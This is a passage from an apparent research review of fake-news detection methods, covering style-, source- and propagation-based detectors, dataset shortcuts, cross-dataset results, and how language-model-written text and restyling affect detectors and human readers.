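Other detectors measure broader features of the writing. Cao and colleagues derived ten such features from theories of persuasion, including reading difficulty, negative sentiment, vagueness and the amount of sourcing. Fake articles tended to be more negative, simpler and vaguer than real ones. But when the researchers ranked the features by importance on two datasets, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order. This gives little support to the idea that fake news has a general style.

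Transformers such as BERT use word order and context, so they can pick up patterns that word counts miss. FakeBERT (2021) feeds BERT's representation of the text into layers that detect short patterns, and its developers reported an F1 of 0.98. Published scores for style-based detectors are hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. In *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) rebuilt FakeBERT and got 0.99 on ISOT, a large collection of news articles, but 0.64 on a set of articles checked by PolitiFact and 0.58 on short political statements.

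### Publishers and accounts

A source-based detector can look the publisher up in a list of reliable and unreliable outlets, or learn the ratings from labelled articles, as Cao and colleagues did. Their input has one column per publisher, with a 1 for the outlet that published the article and a 0 for all others. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, learns how strongly each outlet is associated with the label "fake". The publisher feature accounted for 97.2% of the total feature importance on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, and 45.8% on ReCOVery, a collection of news about COVID-19.

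Cao and colleagues warn against concluding that the publisher is the best guide to truth, because the labels in some datasets may simply follow the publishers. A detector also can't use a publisher's identity to judge an outlet that was absent from its training data, which is a serious gap when anyone can set up a new website in an afternoon. Detectors that rate accounts use information such as an account's age, its followers and the stories it shared earlier, and a new account has little of this. Even a well-founded rating is indirect evidence. Cai and Zafarani (2026) point out in *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* that a source's credibility doesn't settle whether a particular item is true.

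### The sharing graph

Replies and reposts form a tree, with the original post at the root and each later post linked to the one it answers or repeats. Older propagation-based detectors use simple measurements of this tree: its size, its depth (the longest chain of posts), its maximum breadth, and the average distance between two posts. Cai and Zafarani summarise earlier research in which false news tended to spread faster, deeper and more broadly than true news. They also altered trees one post at a time to make a trained classifier more likely to label them fake, and the trees became deeper and more lopsided.

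Bi-GCN, which Bian and colleagues published in 2020, learns its own features with a graph neural network. Every post v starts with an embedding of its text, h_v. At each step the network mixes this list of numbers with those of neighbouring posts. In simplified form, the update is

new h_v = ReLU(W · Σ h_u / √(d_u · d_v))

The sum covers v itself and the posts u linked to it. The number of links, d, is in the denominator so that posts with many links don't dominate. W is a table of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. After two steps, a post's list reflects posts up to two links away.

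As a simple example of this mixing, suppose each post has a value of 1 if it expresses doubt and 0 if it doesn't, and the network takes a plain average. An original post with a value of 0 and three replies, two of them doubtful, gets a new value of (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, which reflects how people reacted to it.

Bi-GCN runs two such networks, one passing information from the original post towards the replies and the other passing it back up. It adds the original post's features to every node, averages over all nodes in each network, joins the two averages and converts the result into a probability for each label. Rewording the original post changes only part of the detector's input. However, someone who controls enough of the replying accounts can also mislead the detector through the replies.

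Patterns of sharing also differ between platforms. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *MPPFND*, collected reactions to claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had checked.

| Platform | Average posts per graph, false claims | Average posts per graph, true claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| YouTube | 304 | 146 |
| X | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Reddit | 322 | 331 |

A detector trained on YouTube data might learn to associate large graphs with falsehood, but that association would not help it on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a separate graph network for each platform and then combined the results.

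### Text and images together

Some fakes consist of a genuine picture with a misleading caption, so neither half looks wrong alone. Multimodal detectors compare the two. In the formulation of Ai and colleagues, one encoder computes an embedding of the text, another computes one of the picture, and the mismatch is

D = 1 − similarity(text, picture)

SAFE, a detector from 2020, is built around a comparison of this kind. Ai and colleagues add a score F for signs that someone has altered or generated the picture and a score I for manipulative framing. A weighted sum combines all three with h, the result of checking the claim against outside evidence:

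s = h + λ_F · F + λ_D · D + λ_I · I

*Fake News Detection* (2026), a review of datasets, cites accuracy gains of up to 8.11% from adding pictures. However, a score that measures the mismatch between a picture and its caption can miss old pictures reused for new events. For example, a photograph of a flood ten years ago closely matches a caption about a flood today, and exposing it takes a reverse image search.

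### LIAR and FakeNewsNet

Two datasets recur throughout this literature. LIAR, released in 2017, contains about 12,800 short statements that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2016. Its six labels are "pants on fire", "false", "barely true", "half true", "mostly true" and "true". Each statement comes with its speaker, the speaker's party and job, the occasion, and a count of the speaker's earlier ratings. According to the dataset's documentation, the count includes the current statement's rating, so a detector that uses it receives part of the answer. A later version, LIAR-PLUS, adds the reasons PolitiFact gave for its ratings.

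FakeNewsNet contains whole articles, with labels from PolitiFact for politics and from GossipCop for celebrity news. It also records who shared each article on Twitter, when, and what people replied, so researchers also use it for propagation-based detectors. GossipCop mostly wrote about false stories, so the developers took celebrity news from the website E! Online and treated all of it as true. This probably explains much of the publisher's 97.2% importance on GossipCop.

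The two collections pose different problems. A statement in LIAR is often a single sentence of ordinary political speech, and its wording does little to separate "half true" from "barely true". An article in FakeNewsNet is much longer but also contains many more clues to its source. *FakeZero* (2025), which presents a detector for Facebook and X, warns that models trained on the standard datasets tend to overfit to formal news prose and perform poorly on conversational text.

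### Where the high accuracies come from

Surveys of fake-news detection report many accuracies above 90%. In *Truth in Text*, Pittman (2025) collected 153 accuracy figures from 40 studies covered by earlier reviews and found a mean of 79%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between families of models, but it varied widely within each family. This could be because accuracy depends more on the dataset than on the model. The mean is hard to use because it gives easy and difficult datasets the same weight.

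Researchers get nearly all such figures by shuffling a dataset, training a detector on most of it and testing it on the rest. The test articles then come from the same publishers, cover the same topics and date from the same period as the training articles. A detector can score highly by recognising the publisher, topic or period.

ISOT is the clearest case. Its 21,417 real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Nobody rated each article for accuracy, so the label "real" means in practice "published by Reuters". Verma looked for shortcuts and found three:

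- The dataset's topic labels for real and fake articles don't overlap. A classifier that saw only the topic label, and none of the text, had a perfect F1 of 1.000.
- The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- With an ordinary random split, 19% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training data.

Removing all three barely helped, lowering F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981, and it was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most predictive words. The remaining signal is a news agency's house style, which is spread thinly over the whole vocabulary and can't be removed by cleaning the data.

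Verma then trained the detector on some topics, such as domestic politics, and tested it on others, such as world news. F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, mostly because the test data had a different proportion of fake articles, which no longer suited the detector's threshold. With the original proportion restored, F1 was 0.943. DistilBERT, a small transformer, did better than the word-counting detector on familiar topics, with an F1 of 0.999. On new topics its F1 fell to 0.689 even with the proportion restored, apparently because the more powerful model had learned the shortcut more thoroughly.

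Detectors trained on ISOT articles from one period worked almost as well on articles from another. But the articles mostly date from 2016 and 2017, and all the real ones come from the same publisher, so the result is weak evidence of how a detector trained in 2017 would perform in 2026. A detector can learn to associate certain names and events with fake stories, and then become less accurate when the news moves on to others.

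The hardest test was LIAR, a set of single sentences, which Verma used to test detectors trained on the long articles in ISOT. The detectors ranked a random false statement as more suspicious than a random true one between 54% and 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None was more accurate than a program that always gives the more common label. Some of this failure was to be expected even from a detector that had learned something real about falsehood, because long articles and single sentences differ greatly.

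### Twelve methods on ten datasets

In March 2026 Dell'Oglio and colleagues published the broadest test of whether detectors work outside their own dataset. They tested 12 methods on English text only and reduced all labels to "real" and "fake". Three methods were classifiers based on TF-IDF. Three were neural networks, including the rebuilt FakeBERT, and two were fine-tuned transformers, BERT and DeBERTa. Another, MERMAID, was designed for unfamiliar subjects and sends each item to specialised sub-models. The last three were generative language models given either an instruction alone or an instruction with a few examples.

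The next table gives F1 scores for DeBERTa, the trained detector that did best on familiar data, and for Qwen3-32B, the best of the generative models.

| Dataset | Fake / real items | DeBERTa, trained on this dataset | DeBERTa, trained on the other nine | Qwen3-32B, instruction only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Celebrity (gossip articles) | 250 / 250 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| CIDII (Islamic issues) | 300 / 422 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
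| FakeVsSatire (politics) | 283 / 203 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| FA-KES (war in Syria) | 378 / 426 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Horne (politics) | 123 / 203 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Infodemic (COVID-19 posts) | 5,031 / 5,526 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| ISOT (news articles) | 22,855 / 21,416 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| LIAR-PLUS (short statements) | 5,654 / 7,130 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 216 / 338 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
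| PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet | 183 / 321 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Each of the 12 methods went through up to four tests: training and testing on the same dataset, training on one dataset and testing on another, training on a small mixture of all ten datasets, and training on nine and testing on the tenth. The figures below are median F1 scores.

| Method | Same dataset | One other dataset | Mixture of all ten | The other nine |
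|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.765 | 0.520 | 0.710 | 0.545 |
| Support vector machine | 0.730 | 0.510 | 0.720 | 0.520 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.695 | 0.515 | 0.600 | 0.530 |
| CNN | 0.560 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.520 |
| BiLSTM | 0.605 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.520 |
| FakeBERT (rebuilt) | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.500 |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.510 | 0.770 | 0.545 |
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
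| MERMAID | – | – | 0.670 | 0.645 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction only | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.660 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B, instruction only | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| Zephyr 7B, instruction only | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.620 | 0.615 |

On an unfamiliar dataset, every trained detector's score fell to about 0.5, only slightly better than guessing. Having more training data did not prevent this. DeBERTa averaged 0.47 on the other general-interest datasets after training on ISOT's 44,000 articles, but 0.68 after training on the 500 gossip articles.

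The mixture of all ten datasets contained only 100 fake and 100 real items from each, but DeBERTa trained on it came within 0.015 of its score on familiar data. A small labelled sample from the right domain thus helped more than tens of thousands of articles from another. This is useful to an organisation that can label a few hundred items from its own stream, but it helps little against a story on a subject nobody has labelled yet.

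Some figures in the last column may be wrong, including the 0.545 for BERT. The published scores for logistic regression and BERT are identical on all ten datasets, as are those for the support vector machine and BiLSTM, which looks like a copying error. The scores for training on one other dataset don't have this problem.

The generative models' scores look steady because the models were given only an instruction and learned nothing from the datasets, so changing the training data can't affect them. The meaningful comparison is between Qwen3-32B's 0.77 and DeBERTa's 0.535 on unfamiliar data. Contamination may still inflate Qwen's score, because the datasets are public and the items date from 2021 or earlier. Dell'Oglio and colleagues think the effect is small, since the models did no better, and sometimes worse, when the prompt included examples from other datasets. That argument is weak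 because unsuitable examples could confuse a model whether or not it had seen the test items before. The results may also understate what generative models can do, since all three are small by the standards of 2026 and the researchers had switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning.

Some of the losses come from the labels rather than the detectors. LIAR-PLUS counts "half true" as real, and two of the datasets count satire as real, so a detector trained to treat invented stories as fake is marked wrong when it flags satire in them. The general pattern held when the researchers left out the datasets with satire. It also agrees with *Fake News Detection*, which reviewed earlier comparisons and found losses from about 8% to more than 40% when detectors were applied to another dataset.

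### Users' own posts

Datasets collected from social media can consist largely of professionally written news, since ordinary users' posts may simply share headlines. *Rethinking Misinformation Detection* (Belanger, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, argues that such text hides models' poor results on what users write themselves. Belanger sorted 1,032 claims about health, politics and war by whether they came from news or from users, and had six open language models judge each claim true or false.

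When the prompt included four worked examples, the models had an estimated 88% chance of judging health claims correctly in news text and 77% in users' text. Without examples, the figures were 76% and 70%, so the examples helped more with news and widened the gap from 6 to 11 percentage points. If news made up 80% of a test set, the average with examples would be 86%, which would hide the weaker result on users' text.

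The gap differed significantly in politics, where the estimates imply that it disappeared or slightly reversed under the same prompt. Belanger's result is therefore a good reason to report the two kinds of text separately, but not a figure for correcting other studies.

### Waiting for the spread, and losing sight of it

Style-based and source-based detectors can judge an article as soon as it appears. A propagation-based detector has to wait until people have reacted, and the story can mislead readers in the meantime. How much this delay matters depends on how far the story would have spread. Suppose a story starts with one share, its shares double every half hour, and a detector needs 64 of them. The detector can decide after three hours. If the story would otherwise have reached 10,000 shares, a platform can still prevent nearly all of them. The detector never classifies a story that stops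 at 40 shares.

Small graphs are common in at least some datasets. In the collection by Zhao and colleagues, graphs on X contained six posts on average, so at most 30% of them could have had 20 or more. If someone used a language model to publish thousands of different stories, each shared only a few times, this kind of detector would have very little data on each one. One compromise is to start with a score based on wording and source and revise it as reactions arrive, although the early score has all the weaknesses of those methods.

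Researchers can also no longer see much of how stories spread. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The loss of access affects old datasets as well as new ones. FakeNewsNet, which originally listed about 23,000 articles, supplies only article links and tweet identification numbers, so users have to download the contents themselves. Because of dead news links, Dell'Oglio and colleagues could get only the PolitiFact part in November 2023 and ended up with 504 articles. Anyone who wants the tweets now also faces X's restrictions.

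The small graphs from X may be another symptom. Zhao and colleagues don't explain them, and their headline search could also have missed many posts. Four of the five earlier datasets they compare with their own date from 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the changes at X. Nobody has measured how much accuracy propagation-based detectors lose when trained on such old or incomplete graphs. The platforms still hold the full records and could run these detectors themselves, but outsiders could not check how well they worked.

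## How language-model text affects the detectors

Language models write in much the same fluent style whether the content is true or false, which could mislead fake-news detectors trained on human writing. The effect is hard to measure, partly because many studies treat "machine-written" and "fake" as the same label.

### Authorship and truth

A news article can belong to any of four groups:

| | True | False |
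|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | A reporter's account of a council meeting | A hoax that someone typed out |
| Written by a language model | A model's accurate summary of the reporter's account | A story that a model invented on request |

A detector of machine-written text separates machine-written articles from human-written ones, whereas a fake-news detector has to separate false articles from true ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 articles, 900 are true. Language models helped write 9% of the true articles, the rate that the audit of American newspapers found for new articles, and half of the false ones. A perfect detector of machine text would flag 81 true articles and 50 false ones. As a fake-news detector, it would have a precision of 38% and miss half of the fakes. If newsrooms used models for 30% of their true articles, precision would drop to 16%, even though the detector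 would still classify the authorship of every article correctly.

Authorship could still be a useful clue if unreliable sites use language models more than reliable ones do. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, cite an analysis in which machine-written articles increased by 342% on misinformation sites and 79% on mainstream ones from January 2022 to April 2023. These are growth rates, so they don't show which kind of site had the larger share of machine-written articles.

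### How detectors of machine text work

One approach measures how predictable a text is, since text from a language model tends to consist of words that the model considers likely. Perplexity summarises this for a text of N words, using the probability p that the model gives each word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(word | earlier words))

The more predictable a passage's words are, the lower its perplexity. If the four words of a short passage have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, its perplexity is about 3.2. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 10. Perplexity-based detectors treat a low value as a sign of machine authorship, but people who write in simple, conventional sentences also produce text with low perplexity. *BAID* (2025) cites earlier research in which widely used detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers for this reason.

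Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine text, and can be very accurate on a narrow type of text. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites one classifier that separated ChatGPT's academic papers from human ones with over 99% accuracy, and another that did so almost perfectly in Japanese. They are less reliable on other text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine abstracts, and research suggesting that text from older and smaller models is easier to detect. It also notes that people edit machine text and mix it with their own, and that neither "human" nor "machine" is then a correct label for the whole text.

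*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that works without information about which model might have written a text. It includes a statistical test that limits how often the classifier wrongly flags human writing as machine-generated. Such limits usually hold only if new human texts resemble the ones used to set them, so a newsroom would still have to test the classifier on its own material.

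A watermark makes detection easier by changing how the model writes. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, each word determines a seemingly random division of the vocabulary into two parts, and the model slightly favours one part when choosing the next word. A program that knows the rule counts the favoured words, g, in a text of T words. If the favoured part makes up a share γ of the vocabulary, the test score is

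z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.5, a person's 200-word text should contain about 100 favoured words. A text with 130 has a z of 4.2, and a score that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 human texts. This is much stronger evidence of machine authorship than low perplexity, but it is available only if the model's developer added the watermark. The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

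Provenance standards attach a signed record of origin to a file. Loth and colleagues' *Industrialized Deception* reports that C2PA, the main standard for images and video, was extended to plain text in December 2025. It also cites a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that such a record establishes who signed the content but not whether it is true. A propaganda site could validly sign a false story.

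### Grover and the limits of stylometry

The confusion between authorship and truth goes back at least to Grover, a model that both generated and detected news articles. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Grover represents an article as a set of fields and learns their joint probability,

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

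so it can write a body to match a given headline, or a headline to match a body. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. When people rated articles for trustworthiness on a scale up to 3, human-written propaganda averaged 2.19 and Grover's versions of it 2.42.

Zellers and colleagues trained several detectors on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 Grover-written articles. The detector based on Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the others. The researchers concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own articles, and attributed its success to traces left by generation. Choosing words at random lets the text drift away from normal writing as it gets longer, and restricting the choice to likely words leaves patterns of its own.

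The comparison favoured Grover because its detector started from an earlier stage of the same training run as the generator. The 92% measures only how well the detector told machine-written articles from human-written ones. The human-written articles in this test were all ordinary news. Grover wrote the others from the headlines and other details of ordinary news, and nobody checked whether they were false.

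Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, used Grover's detector to study both questions. (Stylometry is the statistical analysis of writing style.) In one experiment, Grover added a sentence to CNN articles answering a question about the story, and people labelled the answers true or false. In another, a program reversed the meaning of a few statements in *New York Times* articles. The researchers trained the detector on examples from each experiment before testing it.

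| What the detector had to distinguish | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Human article from one with a single machine-written sentence | 95% |
| Human answer from Grover's answer | 83% |
| True answer by Grover from false answer by Grover | 71% |
| Original article from one with ten altered statements | 65% |
| Original article from one with two altered statements | 53% |

Even the 71% figure overstates the detector's ability. An answer counted as false if any part of it was wrong, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length was right 56% of the time. The detector's accuracy was 62% on false answers of ten words or fewer.

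A volunteer who judged the answers without looking anything up had an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, reached 0.84. The size of this gap is uncertain because the test had only one person in each condition and about 100 examples, but its direction supports the researchers' recommendation to check facts rather than style. The labels for altered articles are less dependable, because the alteration had really changed the meaning in only 60% of those that volunteers took for originals, and the rest should not count as mistakes.

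### Detectors that learn to distrust machine text

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers added articles it had generated to the training data of fake-news detectors. Su and colleagues trained ten detectors on three groups of articles based on FakeNewsNet: true articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. They then tested the detectors on a fourth group not in the training data, true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table gives the share of celebrity news articles in each group that four of the detectors labelled correctly.

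| Detector | Human, true | Human, fake | Machine, fake | Machine, true | Machine, true (after retraining) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa-Large | 80.9% | 78.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 90.7% |
| BERT-Large | 87.4% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 52.6% | 89.5% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.6% | 67.6% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 94.1% |
| ALBERT-Large | 93.0% | 56.4% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% |

RoBERTa-Large rejected three-quarters of the fourth group, the accurate machine-written articles, because every machine-written article in its training data was fake. During training, it could label all the machine-written articles correctly by recognising ChatGPT's style and ignoring the content. Without this fourth group in the test, the detector would appear to have solved the problem of machine-written fakes.

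Su and colleagues then added paraphrased true articles to the training data, so that machine style no longer predicted the label. This raised RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on machine-written true articles to 90.7% and on human-written fakes from 78.0% to 84.5%. Their before-and-after comparison omits human-written true articles and machine-written fakes, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on those fell. The paraphrases came from a single model, and another model's style could bring back some of the errors.

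Later datasets can have the same gap. *Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models* (Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe, 2025) tested eight classifiers on three classes: real news, human-written fakes and machine-written fakes. These classes are more informative than a single "fake" label, but none covers accurate machine-written news, so a classifier can do well on machine-written fakes just by detecting that a machine wrote them.

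*A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* compares true and false Portuguese articles written by people and by three models from 2024. The machine-written articles differed consistently from the human ones under several generation settings. Machine-written misinformation was more positive, formal and coherent. Cao and colleagues had found that fake articles in older datasets tended to be negative, simple and vague. A detector that learned those cues from human-written fakes could therefore mistake a model's false article for real news.

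### The same falsehood in a different style

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, reached the opposite result to Su and colleagues. They took false stories from the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet and had ChatGPT produce new versions of them. Ten online workers and several language models then judged samples of each version. The table shows the share that the workers and GPT-4, reasoning step by step, recognised as false.

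| Version of the false story | Readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, written by a person | 40.7% | 62.6% |
| Paraphrased by ChatGPT | 38.4% | 56.0% |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT in a more serious style | 24.2% | 53.6% |
| Expanded by ChatGPT from its opening sentences | 21.4% | 41.6% |

The detectors' different training probably explains the contradiction. The detectors Su and colleagues tested had been trained on thousands of machine-written fakes and had learned to reject their style. GPT-4 had no such training for the task, so it could treat a serious tone as a sign of reliability, as the readers apparently did. In both cases, the style affected the verdict although it had no bearing on whether the text was true.

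The effect Chen and Shu found was not uniform for GPT-4, which recognised slightly more of the paraphrases than of the originals on a set of COVID-19 misinformation. Their generated set also contained no true stories, so they could not measure false-positive rates, and a reader who called everything false would have scored 100%.

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used a language model to rewrite fake articles in the style of a mainstream broadcaster and true ones in the style of a tabloid, then tested 13 detectors on both. The F1 score of Llama 2 13B fell the most, from 71 to 33 out of 100. Fine-tuned detectors also lost accuracy, by amounts that varied with the dataset.

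| Dataset | RoBERTa's F1 on original articles | RoBERTa's F1 on rewritten articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 |
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Labeled Unreliable News | 82.1 | 52.5 |

The experiment is close to a worst case because it reversed the usual styles of both real and fake news. Someone spreading disinformation has a reason to make it sound respectable, but a newspaper has little reason to make accurate reporting sound like a tabloid. The drops therefore combine missed fakes with false alarms that would be less common in practice.

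Wu and colleagues also built a detector, SheepDog, that learns to ignore style. For each training article, a language model writes one version in a reliable-sounding style and one in a sensational style. Training then minimises a sum of penalties, including

penalty = error on the original + average difference between the original's prediction and those for the two rewrites

so the detector loses points whenever rewording changes its answer. A further penalty trains it to recognise problems with the content, such as a lack of credible sources. In the researchers' tests, SheepDog withstood restyling better than earlier detectors. It still doesn't look anything up, so a consistent answer across styles can be consistently wrong.

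### MANYFAKE and mixed-truth articles

Most articles in these experiments were either entirely true or entirely false. Wang, Koneru and colleagues argue in *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) that harmful AI-generated news often places a few falsehoods in an accurate story. Their benchmark, MANYFAKE, contains 6,798 fake articles. One-third were made by expanding a false statement or inventing an event, and the rest by other methods.

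The dataset starts from 4,000 claims that Snopes had checked, half of them true. GPT-5 mini wrote most of the articles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those that imitated real ones. A smaller model then revised each article, either over one to three rounds or by producing three versions and choosing the most convincing. The final set covers eight subjects and has equal numbers of articles from six methods. Two researchers reviewed 480 early drafts and agreed on 93.5% of them. After the team filtered out refusals and similar failures, about 4% of the reviewed drafts still contained news that could not be confirmed as true or false.

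Eleven language-model settings then classified every article as fake or real. The next table shows the share of articles that each of four settings flagged as fake, with the two revision methods combined.

| How the article was made | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expanded from a false statement | 29% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
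| Event invented on a given subject | 11% | 66% | 80% | 91% |
| Fabrication in the style of a real article | 13% | 62% | 65% | 76% |
| Invented background for a claim | 1% | 51% | 62% | 74% |
| True claim with the wrong context | 2% | 45% | 57% | 65% |
| Small changes to the facts | 2% | 49% | 52% | 63% |

Gemini 3 Flash with medium thinking performed best on every method. It flagged about 95% of the articles built on a false statement, but only 61% to 66% of those with minor misrepresentations, depending on how the articles had been revised. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning improves detection, but their figures support this consistently only for Gemini. GPT-5.1 did worse with medium reasoning than with none on three of the six methods, including invented events, where its detection rate fell from 72% to 66%.

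MANYFAKE contains no true articles, so it cannot measure false-positive rates. Some of the improvement from GPT-4o to the newer models could therefore come from a greater tendency to answer "fake" rather than a better ability to tell false articles from true ones. This is plausible because two of the commercial models in *From Leniency to Suspicion* rejected more than two-thirds of true claims. Differences between the rows are more informative, because each model has the same tendency to answer "fake" in every row. For all four models in the table, the articles that mixed in accurate material were harder to detect than those built on a false statement.

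The models also had to answer without evidence. Their prompts contained the title and text and required a yes-or-no answer, with "uncertain" not allowed, and Wang and colleagues mention no search tool. The test therefore measures how well a model can detect a falsehood from memory or from the story's implausibility. Memory may have helped most with the false statements, since Snopes had already published fact-checks of them. A system that searched for evidence might do much better on a wrong date or name if a reliable source gave the correct one. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 both date from late 2025, so newer models may also do better.

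Other results from the study support checking facts. When Gemini was right, its reasoning summaries mostly cited factual inconsistencies and incorrect people or organisations. Articles that cited invented authorities were among the easier to flag, probably because each citation added another falsehood to find. Gemini and GPT-5.1 did best on articles about AI and technology and much worse on those about COVID-19 and public health.

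The labels are less certain for mixed-truth articles. Wang and colleagues labelled an article as fake based on how it was produced and did not check every claim. A method meant to introduce a subtle error may sometimes have produced an article with almost nothing wrong in it, and a model that classified it as real would have been unfairly marked wrong.

*Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2025), an earlier study by members of the same group, used both true and false news. In it, 110 people worked with language models to create 252 fake stories, and 84 others tried to identify them. Readers and models were both about 60% accurate on the fakes, but the models were about 68% better than readers at recognising real news. The models' accuracy on fakes therefore did not come simply from labelling everything fake.

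The obvious way to handle a mixed-truth article is to split it into claims and check each one, but errors then accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects a share a of true claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one claim in a wholly true article with n claims is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a fact-checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a rule that labels an article fake when any claim fails would mislabel about 55% of accurate articles with 40 claims. It would be more useful to report the disputed sentence and its evidence, and leave the rest of the article unlabelled.

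### What readers notice

People are an unreliable backup for the detectors. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, showed 89 people ten true articles about South Africa and ten versions that GPT-4o had altered to include false information. Participants rated each article from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

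The study reports how far the ratings were from ideal. Converted back into averages, these distances give about 3.3 for true articles and 3.4 for fake ones, so participants as a group trusted the fakes slightly more. The 56 South Africans were closer to the ideal than the other participants on true articles and further from it on fake ones. They gave higher ratings to both kinds, so this pattern doesn't mean that local knowledge helped with one and hurt with the other.

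In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants rated news fragments on two separate scales, one for whether a person or a machine had written the text and one for whether the news was genuine. The dataset contains 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who saw text from six models released between 2022 and 2024. Authorship ratings stayed near the middle of the scale for every model, with no significant difference between human and machine text. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate on both scales, and accuracy declined after about 30 items.

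This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison with human writing may rest on only about 50 judgements. The reported numbers also conflict. The study says that each of its 1,054 participants judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgements. Still, its conclusion that people can't reliably recognise machine text agrees with earlier research. In one test that Schlippe and colleagues cite, training raised readers' accuracy on GPT-3 text to only 55%.

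Participants in both studies saw isolated articles and could not look anything up, so the results are consistent with the better performance of Schuster's volunteer who consulted outside sources. The results also suggest that advising readers to look for signs of machine writing would do little to protect them.

### Machine-run accounts and comments

Restyling an article does less to mislead a propagation-based detector, but language models can also write the replies it relies on. An automated account can comment on a story, answer other users and maintain a consistent personality at little cost. In *Industrialized Deception*, Loth and colleagues argue that computing power now limits the size of disinformation campaigns more than human labour does.

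Fake replies could alter a detector's input. In the simplified graph network described earlier, an original post and three replies, two of them doubtful, had an average doubt of 2/4, or 0.5. If six machine-run accounts add replies that express no doubt, the average falls to 2/10, or 0.2, although no real reader has changed their mind. Such accounts could also post doubtful replies under an accurate story to make it look suspicious. Fake replies and reposts would also change the size and shape of the sharing graph.

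Experiments have shown that detectors are vulnerable to such changes. Wu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that manipulated social engagement or added malicious machine-written comments. These experiments test a detector's weaknesses but don't measure how often real campaigns exploit them. Loth and colleagues describe campaigns run by autonomous agents but don't measure their effect on detectors.

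Evidence from real platforms is still indirect. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding context to posts. AI-generated misinformation came from smaller accounts than other misinformation but was more likely to go viral. This would be a problem for detectors that use a small following to predict that a post will have little reach. However, the study includes deepfakes as well as text, and covers only posts that someone noticed and flagged. It also classifies content rather than accounts, so real people may have posted and spread the AI-generated items.

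Loth and colleagues propose looking for coordinated behaviour instead of judging each post separately. For example, a platform could investigate accounts that repeatedly promote the same stories within minutes of each other. Genuine campaigners and fans also coordinate, so the platform would need evidence beyond timing, such as shared control of the accounts. Like authorship, coordination doesn't show whether a story is true.

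## Volume, cost and false alarms

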